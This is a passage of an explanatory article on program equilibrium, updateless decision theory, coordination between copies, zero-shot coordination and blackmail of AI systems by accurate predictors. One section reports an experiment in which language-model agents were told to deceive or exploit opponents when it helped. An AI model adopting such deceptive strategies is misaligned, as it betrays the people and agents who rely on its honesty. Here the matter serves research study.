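FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. This earns FairBot 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

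PrudentBot runs its second test with the extra axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to confirm that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because it has to show that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates.

The table gives the resulting payoffs, with the row program's first.

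| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others against each of these opponents, but no program does best against every possible opponent. Someone could submit a program that defects only when its opponent's code exactly matches PrudentBot's.

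UDT and FDT agents would also exploit CooperateBot, because they defect when the opponent's move does not depend on theirs. They cooperate with a copy because their cooperating means the copy cooperates too, not because they are friendly to one another by nature.

An agent's best policy also depends on which opponents it expects to meet. Suppose a share *m* of its possible opponents cooperate with everyone, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with CooperateBot. An agent that always cooperates earns 2. An agent that exploits the unconditional cooperators earns 3 from them and 1 from the rest, or 2*m* + 1 on average. Exploitation therefore earns more when *m* exceeds one half.

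### Limited searches and wrong guesses

FairBot as described could search for a proof forever. Critch limited it to proofs of up to *k* characters. Critch and colleagues call the limited version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". To show that two DUPOCs still cooperate, Critch had to prove a bounded form of Löb's theorem.

Let □<sub>*k*</sub>*P* mean that *P* has a proof of at most *k* characters, and let *P*[*k*] be a statement that mentions *k*. Suppose the system proves that □<sub>*k*</sub>*P*[*k*] → *P*[*k*] for all *k* above some threshold. Then, for all large enough *k*, *P*[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* characters. If *P*[*k*] is the statement that DUPOC cooperates with its own copy, the condition holds because DUPOC cooperates whenever it finds such a proof.

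Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, what DUPOC would do, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. Many reasoned that DUPOC must prove that it proves that it proves, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. The self-referring sentence in Löb's argument avoids this regress.

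CUPOD reverses DUPOC's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with large search limits defect against each other, by the same theorem with the moves swapped. This happens even though CUPOD seems nicer than DUPOC, since it never exploits an opponent that cooperates. Critch and colleagues suggest that, similarly, two organisations that cooperate only because they do not understand each other well may stop cooperating once they become transparent.

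Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Swapping the moves in one program's code produces the other program, but it does not swap the moves inside the system that checks the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by defining a proof system in which the symbols for the two moves are interchangeable, so that swapping them turns any valid proof into another of the same length. The two programs' proof searches must then succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, so DUPOC would have proved the false claim that CUPOD cooperates. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

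Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove the conditional "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues show that, for large *k*, it defects against every opponent, although Critch and colleagues state, in an exercise marked as easy, that it cooperates with CooperateBot. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the conditional, because a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Such a proof would make DIMCID defect, so by the bounded theorem the proof exists.

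PrudentBot is harder to limit in this way. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded version, but whether it cooperates with its own copy depends on an unsolved problem in logic. The bounded version has to prove that another program's proof search will fail, but a proof that no proof of up to *k* characters exists may need more than *k* characters. If it does, the bounded PrudentBot defects against both its copy and DUPOC.

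### Simulation with a chance of stopping

Proof search can also be very slow, since the time to check every text of up to *k* characters grows exponentially with *k*. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a faster method in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). With a small probability *e*, his program cooperates without examining its opponent. Otherwise it gives its own text to the opponent's program as input, runs that program, and copies the resulting move.

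Suppose both players submit this program. The first program either cooperates at once or simulates the second, which either cooperates at once or simulates the first, and so on. The chance that this chain goes beyond *n* programs is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The chain therefore halts with probability 1, after an average of 1/*e* programs, or ten when *e* is 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate and earn 2.

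Now suppose one player submits a program that always defects. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability *e* and otherwise copies the defection. The defector earns an average of

3*e* + 1(1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*.

This is less than 2 whenever *e* is below one half. With *e* at 0.1, the defector earns 1.2.

Defecting only some of the time does not help either. If the other player's program cooperates with probability *q*, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*. The other player's average payoff is then 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*q*. As long as *e* is below one half, this rises with *q*, so the other player does best by always cooperating. Two copies of Oesterheld's program therefore form a program equilibrium. Unlike FairBot, the program sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects, and then earns nothing.

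Critch and colleagues dispute that proof search has to be slower. Their theorem does not depend on the order in which a program examines possible proofs, so two DUPOCs that try the right proof first would finish almost immediately. But the programmers would have to know roughly which proof to try, and a short list of likely proofs would work for fewer kinds of opponent.

The two methods are also compatible, as Oesterheld discusses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Suppose FairBot had a proof that Oesterheld's program was certain to cooperate with it. FairBot would then cooperate, and Oesterheld's program would cooperate whether it stopped early or copied FairBot. Since such a proof would make its own conclusion true, Löb's theorem implies that the proof exists.

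In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study a more general family of simulating programs for games with any number of players. Each program has its own stopping probability and its own rule for responding to the moves it simulates.

### Programs that see only part of each other

Players will often know something about each other's programs without being able to read them in full. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues considered an extreme case in *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023). As Duclaux and colleagues describe it, each program receives a single number that measures how similar the two programs are, and sets its probability of cooperating based on that number. A program might cooperate when the similarity is high and defect when it is low. Two copies would then cooperate, and a player who switched to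 a defecting program would lose the opponent's cooperation if the switch lowered the similarity enough.

That condition is crucial. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always switch to a program that makes any move they like while looking exactly the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players can do this, then when neither player randomises, the only outcomes of program equilibria are the original game's pure-strategy Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

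A player has no reason to submit a trustworthy program if the opponent cannot tell it from a treacherous one. If the opponent judges a program only by whether it looks cooperative, a treacherous program that looks cooperative would receive the same treatment and earn more.

Duclaux and colleagues also tested intermediate levels of transparency on eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. It cooperated if the total probability of opponents it would cooperate with under full information was at least α. One kind of signal showed which programs behaved alike, and another showed which had similar code. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed.

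Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With α at 0.8 and signals about behaviour, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium existed at 0.48. With α at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. These results assume that programs cannot find short proofs that other searches fail. If they can, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

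### Language models as players

Researchers have recently begun to test whether language models can play these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand a strategy from its code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

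The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the programs. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it still scored 84.2%, so it was not relying only on familiar labels such as "tit-for-tat". Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some weaker models a lot, raising Mistral Small's score on the original programs from 40.2% to 79.7%. Models made more mistakes on programs that used randomness.

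In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two agents based on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each write a program to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents then saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs, for ten such cycles in all. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. They ran each pairing ten times. They repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins.

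Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested which agents would last by using the average payoffs in a model of evolution where more successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of the non-deceptive agents was stable, but so was a population of the deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

The experiment is weak evidence about program equilibrium, because the agents could sustain cooperation without reading each other's code. Their programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which needs only the history of moves. A one-shot game would remove that option and test whether the models can write something like FairBot.

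### The folk theorem and the choice of equilibrium

Mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that programs can make stable. As Critch and colleagues recount, Tennenholtz and later Adam Kalai and colleagues characterised the equilibria of such games in results known as folk theorems. Roughly, programs can sustain any payoffs that are *feasible* and *individually rational*. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of moves produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves against an opponent trying to minimise their payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that amount is 1, because a player who defects never gets less.

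The construction extends CliqueBot. The players submit the same program text, which assigns each of them a part. Each program plays its part if the opponent's text matches its own, and otherwise punishes the opponent with the move that most limits their payoff.

The text can also give the players unequal parts, for example by having the first player's program defect 40% of the time and the second player's always cooperate. The first player then averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, and the second averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The second player would prefer the 2 from mutual cooperation, but anyone who submits a different program faces certain defection and gets at most 1. This arrangement is therefore a program equilibrium, as are mutual cooperation, mutual defection and the same arrangement with the roles swapped.

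Game theorists call the problem of which equilibrium players will reach *equilibrium selection*. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, but letting programs read each other's code adds more and so creates this problem. If each player submits the text that would give them 2.4, the texts do not match, both programs defect and each player gets 1. As in Slepnev's number game, each player must guess how much the other will claim.

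Programs like FairBot reduce this difficulty because they can cooperate without having identical code. But their designers have already chosen mutual cooperation as the goal, which is natural in a symmetric game with one outcome that is equally good for both players. Many games have no such outcome, and two programs that search for proofs of different agreements may find neither proof.

The economist Hervé Moulin, whom Critch and colleagues quote, wrote that players need a mediator or a theory to settle which Nash equilibrium to play. Critch and colleagues argue that players who know each other well enough to trust an announced equilibrium could often show each other their programs instead, and so reach better outcomes than a Nash equilibrium allows. Showing programs makes more outcomes available, but the players still need a way to choose among them.

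Evolution might make the choice for them. Duclaux and colleagues looked for the equilibria among their eight programs under full transparency, using payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being the victim. They found three groups of equilibria:

| Probability of mutual cooperation | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 11/18 | 1.5 |
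| 0 | 0 |

They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population, whatever its random starting mix, ended in the fully cooperative group. In some, only DUPOC survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and a version of tit-for-tat. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

These simulations show that cooperation can win out over defection, but not how players would divide the gains. None of the programs can randomise, so none can hold out for a payoff like 2.4 in the earlier example. A population that included such programs might split into groups with incompatible demands. A more flexible program could avoid these clashes by accepting any division that gives it more than mutual defection would. But an opponent that can read its code will offer it the smallest share it accepts.

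## Two copies that must choose differently without talking

Two programs that can read each other's code may still disagree about how to divide the gains. Wei Dai devised a problem in which both players want the same outcome. Someone copies an agent and shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy then chooses option A or option B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

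The copies run the same program, know that they do, and want the same outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is enough for two UDT agents to cooperate. But Dai found that UDT, as he first described it, could leave both copies with nothing when they had to choose differently.

### Choosing an action for one number

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal definition of the original theory, UDT 1, and of Dai's correction, UDT 1.1. A UDT 1 agent that receives an input *X* considers each output *Y* it could return. It relies on what Dai calls a mathematical intuition, a function *M* that gives the probability of each possible history of the world, *E*, if the agent were to return *Y* on input *X*. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility:

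EU<sub>*X*</sub>(*Y*) = Σ<sub>*E*</sub> *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) *U*(*E*),

where *U*(*E*) is the value the agent places on that history.

The copy that sees the number 1 therefore has to estimate what the other copy will do if it chooses A itself. Dai considers two answers:

- Choosing A implies that the other copy chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B implies that the other copy chooses B. Both options then look worthless, and the copy has no reason to prefer either.
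- Choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B. By symmetry, choosing B implies that the other copy chooses A. Both options then look worth $10, so the copy breaks the tie, perhaps by taking the first option in the alphabet. The other copy reasons in the same way about the number 2 and also chooses A. Each expected $10 and gets nothing.

A defender of UDT 1 could reply that the agent needs a better mathematical intuition. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both are right. The agent wins this game with any mathematical intuition that is always certain and always right about both the option the agent takes and the option it rejects.

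But there are two such intuitions, one for each way of choosing differently, and the definition of UDT 1 does not favour either. *M* is also supposed to be a general method for working out consequences, so a designer who picks an *M* for this game because it gives the right answer has solved the problem for the agent.

### Choosing a policy for both numbers

A UDT 1.1 agent sets its number aside and compares whole policies. In McAllister's notation, it looks for the policy *f* that maximises

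EU(*f*) = Σ<sub>*E*</sub> *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*).

The input *X* no longer appears, so both copies do exactly the same calculation. There are four policies to compare:

| Choice on seeing 1 | Choice on seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie. If both copies break the tie by taking whichever comes first in the list, both settle on "A on 1, B on 2". Each copy looks at its own number only after settling on the policy, so the copy that sees 1 chooses A and the copy that sees 2 chooses B.

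This works because exact copies automatically share the tie-breaking rule, however arbitrary it is, as well as the calculation. Without a shared rule, copy 1 could settle on the third policy and copy 2 on the fourth, and both would choose A.

UDT 1 has trouble even when there is no tie. Suppose the copies get $11 each when copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B, and still $10 each for the reverse. UDT 1.1 now finds the single best policy without a tie-break. A UDT 1 agent that sees the number 1 still cannot tell what A is worth, because that depends on what the same program does when it sees the number 2.

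The essay *UDT1.01* describes an agent's selves in different situations as players in one large game, all with the same preferences. A UDT 1 agent acts like a single player who takes the others' moves as given, so the players can settle on a worse outcome even though they want the same thing. Suppose two of them get $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. If each expects the other to press button 1, neither gains by switching alone. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the pairs of moves directly and picks button 2 for both players.

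Comparing every policy is far too slow except in toy problems. With two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, an agent can face 1,023 different situations, depending on what it has observed so far, so it has 2<sup>1023</sup> policies, a number with more than 300 digits. *UDT1.01* points out that no shortcut works in every environment, because an environment could always be built to reward one exact policy and punish all the others. A faster method has to assume that the world is simpler than such environments.

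One such method starts from a guess about the agent's own policy and shifts each choice slightly in the direction that raises the expected payoff. In Dai's game, let *a* and *b* be the probabilities of choosing A on seeing 1 and on seeing 2. Each copy's expected payoff is 10[*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)] dollars. If the guess for *b* is below one half, raising *a* increases the payoff, and the two choices move apart. If both guesses are exactly one half, no small change to either one raises the payoff, so the method stays at $5.

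### The same game without numbers

Suppose nobody shows the copies any numbers and their surroundings look identical. Both copies then receive the same input, so a UDT 1.1 policy can't distinguish between them. If the program is deterministic, both copies choose the same option and get nothing.

The copies can do better by flipping independent coins. If each chooses A with probability *a*, they choose differently with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). This is highest when *a* is one half, where it also equals one half, so each copy expects $5. If their random number generators are also copies and start from the same state, both coins land the same way and the payoff falls back to zero.

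Talking would help only if the copies also had independent coins, because otherwise both would send the same message. With independent coins, each could flip *n* times, read the results as a binary number, and send that number to the other. The copy with the lower number would take A and the other B. If the numbers were equal, each would choose by one more flip. This would raise the expected payoff to 10 − 5/2<sup>*n*</sup> dollars each, or about $9.38 with three flips.

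If the rule instead paid the copies for matching, they would get $10 every time. Game theorists usually treat the two games as the same, because swapping the names of one player's options turns one game into the other. For exact copies the names matter, since a copy that picks "A" can rely on its twin to pick "A" too.

Dai had hoped that agents could reach good and fair outcomes just by pursuing their own preferences while taking logical dependence into account. But in his game, that was not always enough, even for two copies with identical preferences. He suggested that it might be necessary to specify a fair way of merging preferences first, and then work out how to get agents to adopt it.

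### Agents that are only similar

UDT 1.1 chooses for both copies, so it does not need to work out how one copy's choice is related to the other's. Agents with different programs cannot do this and have to estimate how their choices are related.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let *r* be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent does, and *s* the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperation is worth 2*r* and defection is worth 3*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + 2*s*, so the agent does better to cooperate only if *r* − *s* is greater than one half. This condition is met when the other player is more than 75% likely to match whichever move the agent makes, but it isn't enough that their choices match more than three quarters of the time overall.

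Suppose two people choose independently and each defects 95% of the time. Their choices match in 90.5% of games, but each cooperates with probability 0.05 whatever the other does, so *r* and *s* are both 0.05 and cooperating gains nothing. A CDT agent always sets *r* equal to *s* when its act has no causal effect on the other player.

The connection can also come from prediction. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI system facing a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, *r* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.1, even if the programmers and the system think very differently.

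When nobody supplies these probabilities, the agent has to decide which other agents count as deciding along with it. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Foundations of rational agency*, part of a research agenda on cooperation between advanced AI systems, lists three possible definitions of this kind of dependence:

- The agents usually make the same decision across some reference class of problems.
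- An agent's choice is evidence about how many agents in the world choose similarly in similar situations.
- The agents have similar source code, so that one's decision is logical evidence about the other's.

Each definition leaves something for the agent to fill in. The result of the first depends on the reference class, since two agents might agree on almost every arithmetic problem and disagree on most Prisoner's Dilemmas. The second counts similar choices, which requires a standard for what makes two situations similar. The third needs a rigorous account of similarity between programs, because similar code can behave in opposite ways. Changing a single character can turn "cooperate" into "defect". The Effective Altruism Foundation asks for such an account.

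A reader of the agenda pointed out that an agent's reason for cooperating also matters. If an agent cooperates because of an unusual argument, its choice is evidence mainly about other agents likely to find the same argument.

Sometimes the agents' beliefs create the connection. *Anthropic decision theory*, a technical report on a relative of UDT, calls such beliefs "self-confirming linkings", because they are true if the agents hold them. Two agents who both believe that their choices will match will both cooperate, so their choices do match. If both believe instead that their choices are independent, they defect and see no reason to change their minds. The report therefore bases its theory on open promises to act on such linkings in certain situations. A promise helps only if the other agent believes it, and an agent that cooperates because it believes in a linking gets 0 if its opponent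 doesn't share that belief and defects.

### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter proposed in 1983 that people could rely on this kind of connection without being copies. He called thinkers *superrational* if they assume that equally rational people facing the same symmetric problem will reach the same answer. A superrational thinker compares only the outcomes in which everyone reasons alike and chooses the best one.

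The Effective Altruism Foundation repeats an example that Caspar Oesterheld adapted. Twenty people learn from identical letters that they were all chosen for their skill at unusual decisions. Each answers C, which adds $2 to the payoff of each of the others, or D, which adds $5 to their own. Each person gets $38 if everyone answers C and $5 if everyone answers D. But whatever the others do, a participant gets $5 more by answering D than by answering C.

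A participant need not be certain that the others will match them, because a weak connection with many people can be enough. Answering C gives up $5, so it pays if it raises the expected number of other people answering C by more than 2.5. Among 19 others, that is an average rise of about 13 percentage points in each person's probability of answering C, compared with the 50 points needed in the two-player game above.

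Hofstadter tried a similar game on 20 of his friends, in which every pair played a Prisoner's Dilemma. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector would have earned $43 and each cooperator $15, but if everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. His friends had plenty in common and knew who was asking, but they still did not reason alike.

Oesterheld later extended superrationality to agents in distant parts of a very large universe who can never communicate. If enough of them reason similarly, even a weak link between an agent's decision and each of theirs could outweigh what the agent gives up by helping them. The Effective Altruism Foundation thinks the stakes are high enough to justify further study, but it lists several issues that researchers would have to address before such cooperation became a serious possibility, including the limits on what anyone can learn about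 distant agents by simulating them.

Superrationality does not help the unnumbered copies in Dai's game do better than $5. Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma has the same difficulty with twenty people. Each decides whether to send a telegram, and if exactly one person does, that person wins a billion dollars. Superrational players must all use the same rule, so their best strategy is for each to send a telegram with probability 1/20. Exactly one telegram then arrives about 38% of the time.

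### Focal points

People often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points* in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his informal experiments, he asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner they couldn't talk to. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. Two people drawn at random from this group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they flipped coins.

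The payoffs cannot explain this, because matching on tails was worth just as much. The participants shared a habit of saying "heads or tails" in that order, and each expected the others to notice it. Two strangers could use a similar habit in Dai's numbered game by listing the numbers and letters in their usual order and pairing 1 with A and 2 with B.

Coordination can fail if the players see a spade and a club instead of numbers. A player who orders the suits alphabetically puts clubs first, so on seeing a spade they choose B. A player who ranks them as in bridge puts spades first, so on seeing a club they also choose B. Both players looked for an obvious order but found different ones, so they get nothing. Exact copies would avoid this because they would order the suits the same way.

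Focal points also become less reliable when the players prefer different matches. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2008 that labels that helped players coordinate when payoffs were equal often failed when each player earned slightly more from a different match.

### Team reasoning

Sometimes one match is clearly better for both players, yet standard game theory does not imply that they should choose it. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low.

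| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *h* is the probability that the other player chooses High, then choosing High has an expected payoff of 2*h* and choosing Low has an expected payoff of 1 − *h*. A player should choose High only if *h* is greater than one third. The other player faces the same calculation, so each has a reason to choose High only if they already think the other is likely enough to choose it. Both choosing Low is also a Nash equilibrium.

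In practice, nearly everyone chooses High. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach explain this by proposing that people can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" A *team reasoner* finds the combination of moves that is best for the group and then does their part in it. In Hi-Lo, that combination is both players choosing High, so a team reasoner can choose High without any further prediction.

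Team reasoning resembles UDT 1.1, which also picks the best combination of choices first and then looks up the agent's own part. A UDT 1.1 copy can rely on the other copy to do the same because their code is identical, but a team reasoner has to believe that the other player also thinks of the two of them as a team and agrees about what is best for that team.

That belief matters less in Hi-Lo, where someone who expects a partner to choose High does best by choosing it too. It matters a great deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because if only some people reason as a team, defectors earn more on average than the team reasoners, as in Dai's mixed population of UDT and CDT agents. Team reasoning also needs a tie-break when two combinations are equally good for the team, as in Dai's original game.

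### Programs that train separately

Machine learning researchers face a practical version of this problem. In *self-play*, a program learns a cooperative game by playing with copies of itself. It often develops conventions that work only with its training partner. *Zero-shot coordination* is the task of cooperating with an independently trained partner at the first meeting.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated the difficulty in 2020 with a game that has ten levers. Two players win 1 point if both pull the same one of nine identical levers, 0.9 if both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, because those are worth more. Two programs trained separately choose the same one a ninth of the time, so they average 0.11 points, compared with the 0.9 they would have scored if both had pulled the tenth lever.

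Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called *other-play*. Before each training game, it randomly swaps one player's labels for anything the rules treat as interchangeable. A convention such as "always pull the third lever" then works only a ninth of the time even in training, so the program learns to pull the tenth lever.

"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" tests the other-play training method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can score up to 25. A leading self-play method averaged about 24 with its training partners but less than 3 with programs trained in separate runs. Other-play, combined with an extra training task, raised the average with separately trained partners to about 22. In a small trial with human partners, the other-play program averaged nearly 16 and the self-play program about 9.

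Other-play requires the designers to know the game's symmetries and to agree on the training method. It also doesn't help the players in Dai's game. If the labels A and B are interchangeable, knowing one's number no longer helps, because "A on 1, B on 2" fails whenever the partner's labels are reversed. Each player's expected payoff is again $5.

Even players who agree on both the symmetries and the method may also need to agree on a convention. Suppose two players try to pick the same one of two identical levers, twice, and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they match the first time, they can match again by both repeating or both switching. Relabelling the levers changes neither convention, and both score equally well, but a player who repeats will fail to match one who switches.

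In 2021 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play can fail in this way, because it does not choose consistently between incompatible solutions that score equally well. They added a shared tie-breaking rule and proved that the result was optimal for players who share a learning algorithm but no labels. This did not satisfy them, because zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid relying on arbitrary agreements. They concluded that the formal problem did not capture what researchers wanted from it.

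Researchers have since tried to give programs a broader common background instead. Kunal Jha and colleagues (2025) trained programs with a single partner across a huge variety of computer-generated cooperation tasks. A convention that suits only one layout is of little use in the next, so the programs must learn more general habits, such as keeping out of a partner's way. These programs cooperated better with unfamiliar people than programs trained by competing methods did. The approach relies on the partner having similar habits, which is more likely when both players want the same thing.

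## Blackmail by an accurate predictor

Mutual prediction benefits two players who want the same thing, but a blackmailer can also use prediction to find victims who will pay. Soares and Fallenstein describe three problems in which an honest researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy AI system that plays the stock market. The researcher perfectly predicts whether the system would pay $100 million on demand, and uses the prediction to decide whether to demand it. EDT agents pay in evidential blackmail, and CDT agents pay in counterfactual blackmail. CDT agents also pay in retro blackmail, even though they can rewrite themselves first.

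### Evidential blackmail

There are rumours about the head of a company in which the agent has invested. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a real scandal, which would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real, and sends the agent a message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay on receiving the message, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains this rule and asks for $100 million, but does not reveal which of the two cases is true.

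An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is certainly no scandal and it loses only the $100 million. If it refuses, there certainly is a scandal and it loses $150 million. The agent therefore pays, because paying is evidence of a smaller loss.

The average losses, worked out before any message arrives, look very different.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
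|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent that would pay** | Gets the message, loses $100m | No message, loses $150m | $100.2m |
| **Agent that would refuse** | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150m | $0.6m |

The scandal is equally likely in both rows. Being willing to pay affects only the cases in which the message arrives, and it costs the agent an extra $99.6 million on average. The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of behaviour "an irrational policy of managing the news".

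Self-knowledge does not protect EDT agents from this kind of blackmail, although defenders of EDT use it to answer some older examples of managing the news. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent who can feel her own craving already has the evidence about her lesion, so she would learn nothing more about it from smoking. Ellery Eells argued in 1984 that enough self-knowledge protects EDT agents in most such cases. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent pays the blackmailer even if she already knows that she will. She is then confident that there is no scandal, but she still believes that refusing would mean there was one.

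An EDT agent that could bind itself before the message arrived would choose to refuse, because its choice at that point is not evidence about the scandal. It would compare $0.6 million with $100.2 million.

The problem is now better known as XOR blackmail, after the logical "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use this name for a version about a house that may have termites. An infestation would cost the owner $1,000,000, and the predictor asks for $1,000. They use this as their main case against EDT instead of the smoking lesion problem, partly because the smoking lesion problem requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires.

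CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay when they receive the letter, and both think paying could not have affected the termites, but they disagree about what else would have happened if they had paid. A CDT agent with termites believes the letter would still have come, so the infallible predictor would have been wrong. An FDT agent in the same position believes the predictor would have foreseen the payment and never sent the letter.

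In a LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail, because people don't normally use the word this way. The predictor did not put the termites there and does not threaten to do anything. Someone who would refuse to pay receives the letter only if the house really has termites, so for that person it is a free warning.

### Counterfactual blackmail

In counterfactual blackmail, a researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can prevent the crash only by sending the researcher $100 million in that time. The researcher is very risk-averse and will deploy the virus only once quite sure that the agent will pay.

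A CDT agent that learns the virus is in place pays, because paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million. An EDT agent also pays, since the virus is there whatever it does. The researcher can foresee this, and so deploys the virus. If the agent were certain to refuse, the researcher would foresee that too and would not deploy the virus, and the agent would lose nothing.

Before any blackmail occurs, a CDT agent would recommend building an agent that refuses to pay, just as it would choose to rewrite itself before being copied. But once the virus is in place, the CDT agent considers only what paying can still cause.

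Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should choose policies, as UDT does. Such an agent can still respond to each observation as an ordinary CDT agent would, if that is the best policy, but an ordinary CDT agent cannot follow the best policy when it requires a different response. The researcher has to predict what the agent would do on seeing the virus, and the agent acts as if it cannot tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of that prediction. It therefore sets aside the fact that the virus is in place, which Soares and Fallenstein admit may seem strange.

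### Retro blackmail

Letting a CDT agent rewrite itself may not protect it from blackmail, even though it can see in advance that it would be better to refuse. In retro blackmail, the researcher makes the same threat but has a copy of the agent's original source code. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher has taken the code and before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher knows this and takes it into account.

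The agent would benefit from rewriting itself so that it can never pay, because the researcher would foresee this from the original code and not deploy the virus. But a CDT agent does not rewrite itself, because the prediction depends on the original code, and nothing the agent does now can affect that code.

Let *x* be the probability the agent assigns to the researcher expecting it to pay. If the agent keeps its program, it expects to lose 100*x* million dollars. If it rewrites itself, it expects to lose 150*x* million, because the virus is just as likely to arrive and the agent will no longer be able to pay to prevent the damage. Rewriting therefore looks worse whenever *x* is above zero. The researcher can follow the same reasoning, and so deploys the virus.

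The agent may even pay to stay vulnerable. If it is certain that the researcher expects it to pay, a patch that made it refuse would appear to cost it $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that it would spend $49 million to prevent the patch. It would then also pay the researcher, losing $149 million in all. An agent that accepted the patch would have lost nothing, because the researcher would have foreseen its refusal.

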